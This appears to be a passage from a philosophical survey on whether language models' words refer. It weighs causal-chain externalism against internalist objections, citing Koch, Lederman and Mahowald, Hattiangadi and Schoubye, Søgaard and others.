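Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be very demanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference or communities. At most, it is an implicit intention to go along with how others use the word. They leave open whether a language model could have even this implicit intention.

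Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model can refer with a name without intending to follow its existing use. He separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, so later uses require only that they do not intend to change the reference. When someone first learns a name, something has to ensure that they will continue the existing practice. In people this is an intention, but Koch thinks a language model's design can do the same, because developers build the system to use words as they are used in its training text.

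This preserves the purpose of Kripke's condition, which was to exclude cases like the aardvark. But a language model will call an aardvark Napoleon if a user asks for such a story. This is consistent with the training text, in which people also reuse names, but it means the design alone can't determine which Napoleon a sentence is about, so context is also needed.

Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion but reject Koch's argument for it. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that networks learn words very differently from people and can't use them in all the ways people do, such as to describe a beach ball they see. He proposes that sensitivity to grammar is enough for a network to produce real words with their usual meanings. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that his claim is about which practice the network continues,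 not how it does so. He also doubts that grammar is enough. A cough that sounds like "go" is not the word "go", even if the person coughing knows English grammar, because they did not intend to say it. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a language model's names belong to human chains, but accepts that its outputs can have a derivative kind of meaning and truth.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all such views. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes that she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, she need not have thought about this explicitly. It is enough that her concept of the animal, not of the sports equipment, led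 her to say the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even these implicit intentions, partly because a network encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. In higher layers, "bat" can have one hidden state in a text about animals and another in a text about cricket. Researchers could test whether one of these states leads the network to write "bat", which is roughly the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that neither state is about animals or sports equipment. Their argument would then rest on the network's lack of contact with bats rather than on ambiguity, and externalists deny that reference requires such contact.

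Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that networks learn to predict tokens, not to communicate. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea replies that people have intentions even though a description of their firing neurons would not mention them. The reply shows that a mechanical description can't rule out intentions, but it provides no evidence that language models have any.

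The name "Muhammad" raises a problem for Cappelen and Dever. Millions of people share it, and the dominant source of a network's information may be a famous boxer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would then be referring to the boxer. An externalist should answer that the relevant history includes the current conversation, in which the name came from the customer's records, and not just the word's history in the training text.

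Baggio and Murphy respond to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position in *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024). They deny that causal chains explain reference in general, though Søgaard reports that they seem to accept this explanation for some kinds of words. They also object that tokens need not match the words or parts of words that have causal histories. If a network splits "Peano" into "Pe" and "ano", no chain of speakers connects either piece to Peano. But a photocopier registers only light and dark patches, which have no such history either, and "Peano" on the copied page still refers to Peano.

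### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a cultural technology that, like libraries and printing presses, transmits what people have written. On this view, a network's words refer only derivatively. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) develops a comparison with photocopiers. A biographer's word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, and so does the same word on a photocopy, even if the machine copied the page by accident.

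The difficulty is that language models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs:

- One program copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its reference. If by luck they line up as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the whole string still means nothing, because nothing but chance put the words together.
- Another program takes that sentence from a text and replaces the name with a random one. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a meaningful sentence.

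They think that in language models, intelligibility is the feature that carries over from the training text to the output. A network trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So new sentences can inherit their meaning from old ones.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language, English*, that has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its speakers wrote the same texts as English speakers, a network trained on them would end up with the same weights, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that networks aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But their example changes only what the text means, and the text is still intelligible because speakers of English* understand their own language. A photocopier would also process both languages identically, yet a copied page of English* would still mean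 what its author meant.

Lederman and Mahowald find another problem more serious. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for them, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had used it for him before. In a second task, the network would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and describe them, which would be even harder to explain by copying. Lederman and Mahowald expect language models to manage this, but present it as a proposal.

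They consider whether the missing link could come from human intentions at some other point:

| Possible source | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the network's answers | Networks without such training could probably do the task too |
| The network's creators | Another team might build the same network for a purpose unrelated to conversation |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process might produce the same prompt |
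| The reader | A reader could interpret marks made by the wind equally well |

They regard the appeal to readers as the most promising of these, but suggest a simpler explanation, that the network *intends* "Marion Starlight" to name Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count the new names as some evidence that language models have intentions.

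Kripke's theory offers another explanation, because a description can also fix a name's reference. If "Committee of Public Safety" has inherited its reference, the description of Marion Starlight can pick out Robespierre, much as a detective's description picks out Jack the Ripper. Koch thinks language models could introduce names in this way. Someone still has to stipulate that the name goes with the description, but the user does that in the prompt.

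Lederman and Mahowald would point again to the randomly generated prompt, where no user stipulates anything. But they also hold that random words that happen to form a sentence have no meaning as a whole. It is therefore far from obvious that a reply to such a prompt refers to Robespierre, and the case for intentions looks weaker.

### Whether only chatbots can refer

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that language models that perform only linguistic tasks cannot understand human languages, but that chatbots might. People can share a concept without fully understanding it. For example, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still have both concepts. Butlin treats a chatbot's lack of perception as another form of incomplete understanding. A chatbot would depend heavily on what people tell it about particular parts of the world, so it could acquire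 their concepts by using their language.

According to Søgaard, Butlin requires a system to defer to experts, to treat repeated uses of a word as being about the same thing, and to use a concept in a way that varies with the facts. Søgaard replies that language models already meet all three conditions if the people who wrote their training text count as experts.

The reply is weakest for deference. In text prediction, a common mistake can outweigh an expert's correction. An expert can correct a chatbot directly, though the correction may last only until the conversation ends. This gives chatbots an advantage over systems that only predict text, but Luke could refer to Peano without first being corrected.

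### Three hard cases

Søgaard uses several thought experiments against externalist views.

**Identical networks with different histories.** A developer trains network A to predict text, then gives a copy, B, further training as a chatbot. A was already so good at dialogue that the extra training changes nothing. On the view that only chatbots' words refer, B's words refer and A's do not, although the two networks have the same weights. When people copy both networks across the internet, whether a copy's words refer will depend on which network it came from, which Søgaard finds absurd.

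An externalist can answer that Twin Earth already involves two speakers who are alike inside but refer to different things. This answer is only partly satisfying, because those speakers live among different liquids, whereas A and B may run on the same computer. Externalists who trace reference to the training text have a better answer, which is that the words of both A and B refer because both learned from the same text. Someone who thinks reference requires feedback could say that feedback kept B as it was, since it would have corrected wrong answers, just as natural selection can preserve a trait without changing it.

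In a variant, one company trains a copy of a network to be non-sexist and another trains a copy to be socialist, but the resulting networks happen to be identical. Søgaard asks whether their outputs would mean different things. An externalist can say no, because neither company changed what the words refer to. Søgaard also worries that a difference in the hundredth decimal place of one weight could decide whether a network refers. An externalist can allow that reference has borderline cases, as "tall" does.

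If a causal connection to text is enough to understand language, then a network that has only memorised its training text understands it, and so does one that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. Søgaard thinks this makes externalism far too permissive.

The best answer separates reference from understanding. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him, but nobody thinks the copier understands the text. The network that has learned only about capital letters would produce mostly gibberish, so on Lederman and Mahowald's account its strings would not be meaningful sentences. This defence works, but it means we would learn very little about a network by showing that its words inherit reference.

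Suppose two networks start from different random weights, learn from the same text, and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between "slams" and "door", while the other relies on a spurious link between "Benny" and "door". Their causal connections to the text are the same, so an externalist has no reason to say that the first network understands better. Søgaard also argues that a purely externalist account of a network must be incomplete, because the final network depends partly on its random starting weights, which external factors don't fully determine.

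He considers the reply that networks with different starting values often end up with similar structures, and remarks that this would defend externalism on internalist grounds. A more direct reply is that externalism is only a theory of reference. Luke and a classmate may remember the sentence about Peano quite differently, and one may reason about it much better, but both refer to Peano. The argument shows that the training text does not determine the network's weights, but this leaves open whether the text determines what the network's words refer to.

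### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard sorts the debate into five standard positions and adds his own:

| Position | Supporters, as Søgaard classifies them | What secures reference |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller | Nothing, and there is no inferential meaning either |
| Inferential meaning only | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy | Nothing, but relations among words provide inferential meaning |
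| Reference through structure | Søgaard in earlier work | A match between the network's internal structure and what its words are about |
| Reference through chains | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald; Koch | Causal links to things through the people who wrote the text |
| Reference for chatbots only | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | Feedback from people |
| Structure and external links | Søgaard | Internal structure for some words, and external links for others |

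The table makes some of these philosophers sound more definite than they are. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the main question open, and Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough.

Søgaard defends the last position by arguing that structure fixes what colour words refer to, while chains of speakers fix what proper names refer to. This is plausible for names, since Peano's place among other mathematicians doesn't prevent Luke from being wrong about him. For colours, it faces the same difficulties as Søgaard's reply to Newman. The position also needs a rule for cases where structure and the chain of speakers conflict. Suppose a network learned "crimson" from people who used it for a deep red, but its hidden state for the word matches the place of orange among the colours. The network uses "crimson" correctly for orange if structure fixes the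 reference, but has a mistaken picture of crimson if the chain does. Ordinary speakers would probably say that the network is mistaken, which suggests that chains matter for colour words too.

### What inspecting a network can't reveal

If researchers on Earth and Twin Earth trained language models on identical texts from before modern chemistry, with the same starting values, the networks would have exactly the same hidden states, and every probe and intervention would give the same result on both. Yet if externalism is right, "water" would refer to H₂O in the Earth network's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth network's. In that case, researchers can't determine what a network's words refer to from its hidden states alone, and also need to know where the training text came from.

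On Earth they usually know this, so they rarely notice that they are relying on it. A researcher who trains a probe to detect "Peano" takes the label from the same community of speakers that wrote the network's training text. The history matters more in unusual cases, such as an invented name or a name that many people share.

Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Lederman and Mahowald mostly discuss the words a network produces rather than its hidden states. "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet, but no part inside the copier has to represent him. Likewise, a network could write "The chest is empty" with its ordinary meaning even if none of its hidden states were about a chest. Extending externalism to hidden states requires an account of how an internal state inherits content from a word. Cappelen and Dever's causal sources might provide one, and so might a history in which training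 preserved the state because it tracked something.

A causal connection alone does not establish reference because, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, not every effect represents its cause. Probes and interventions could find a hidden state that combines what the text says about Peano, or show whether the network distinguishes between two people called Muhammad. We would still need the history of the text to identify those people.
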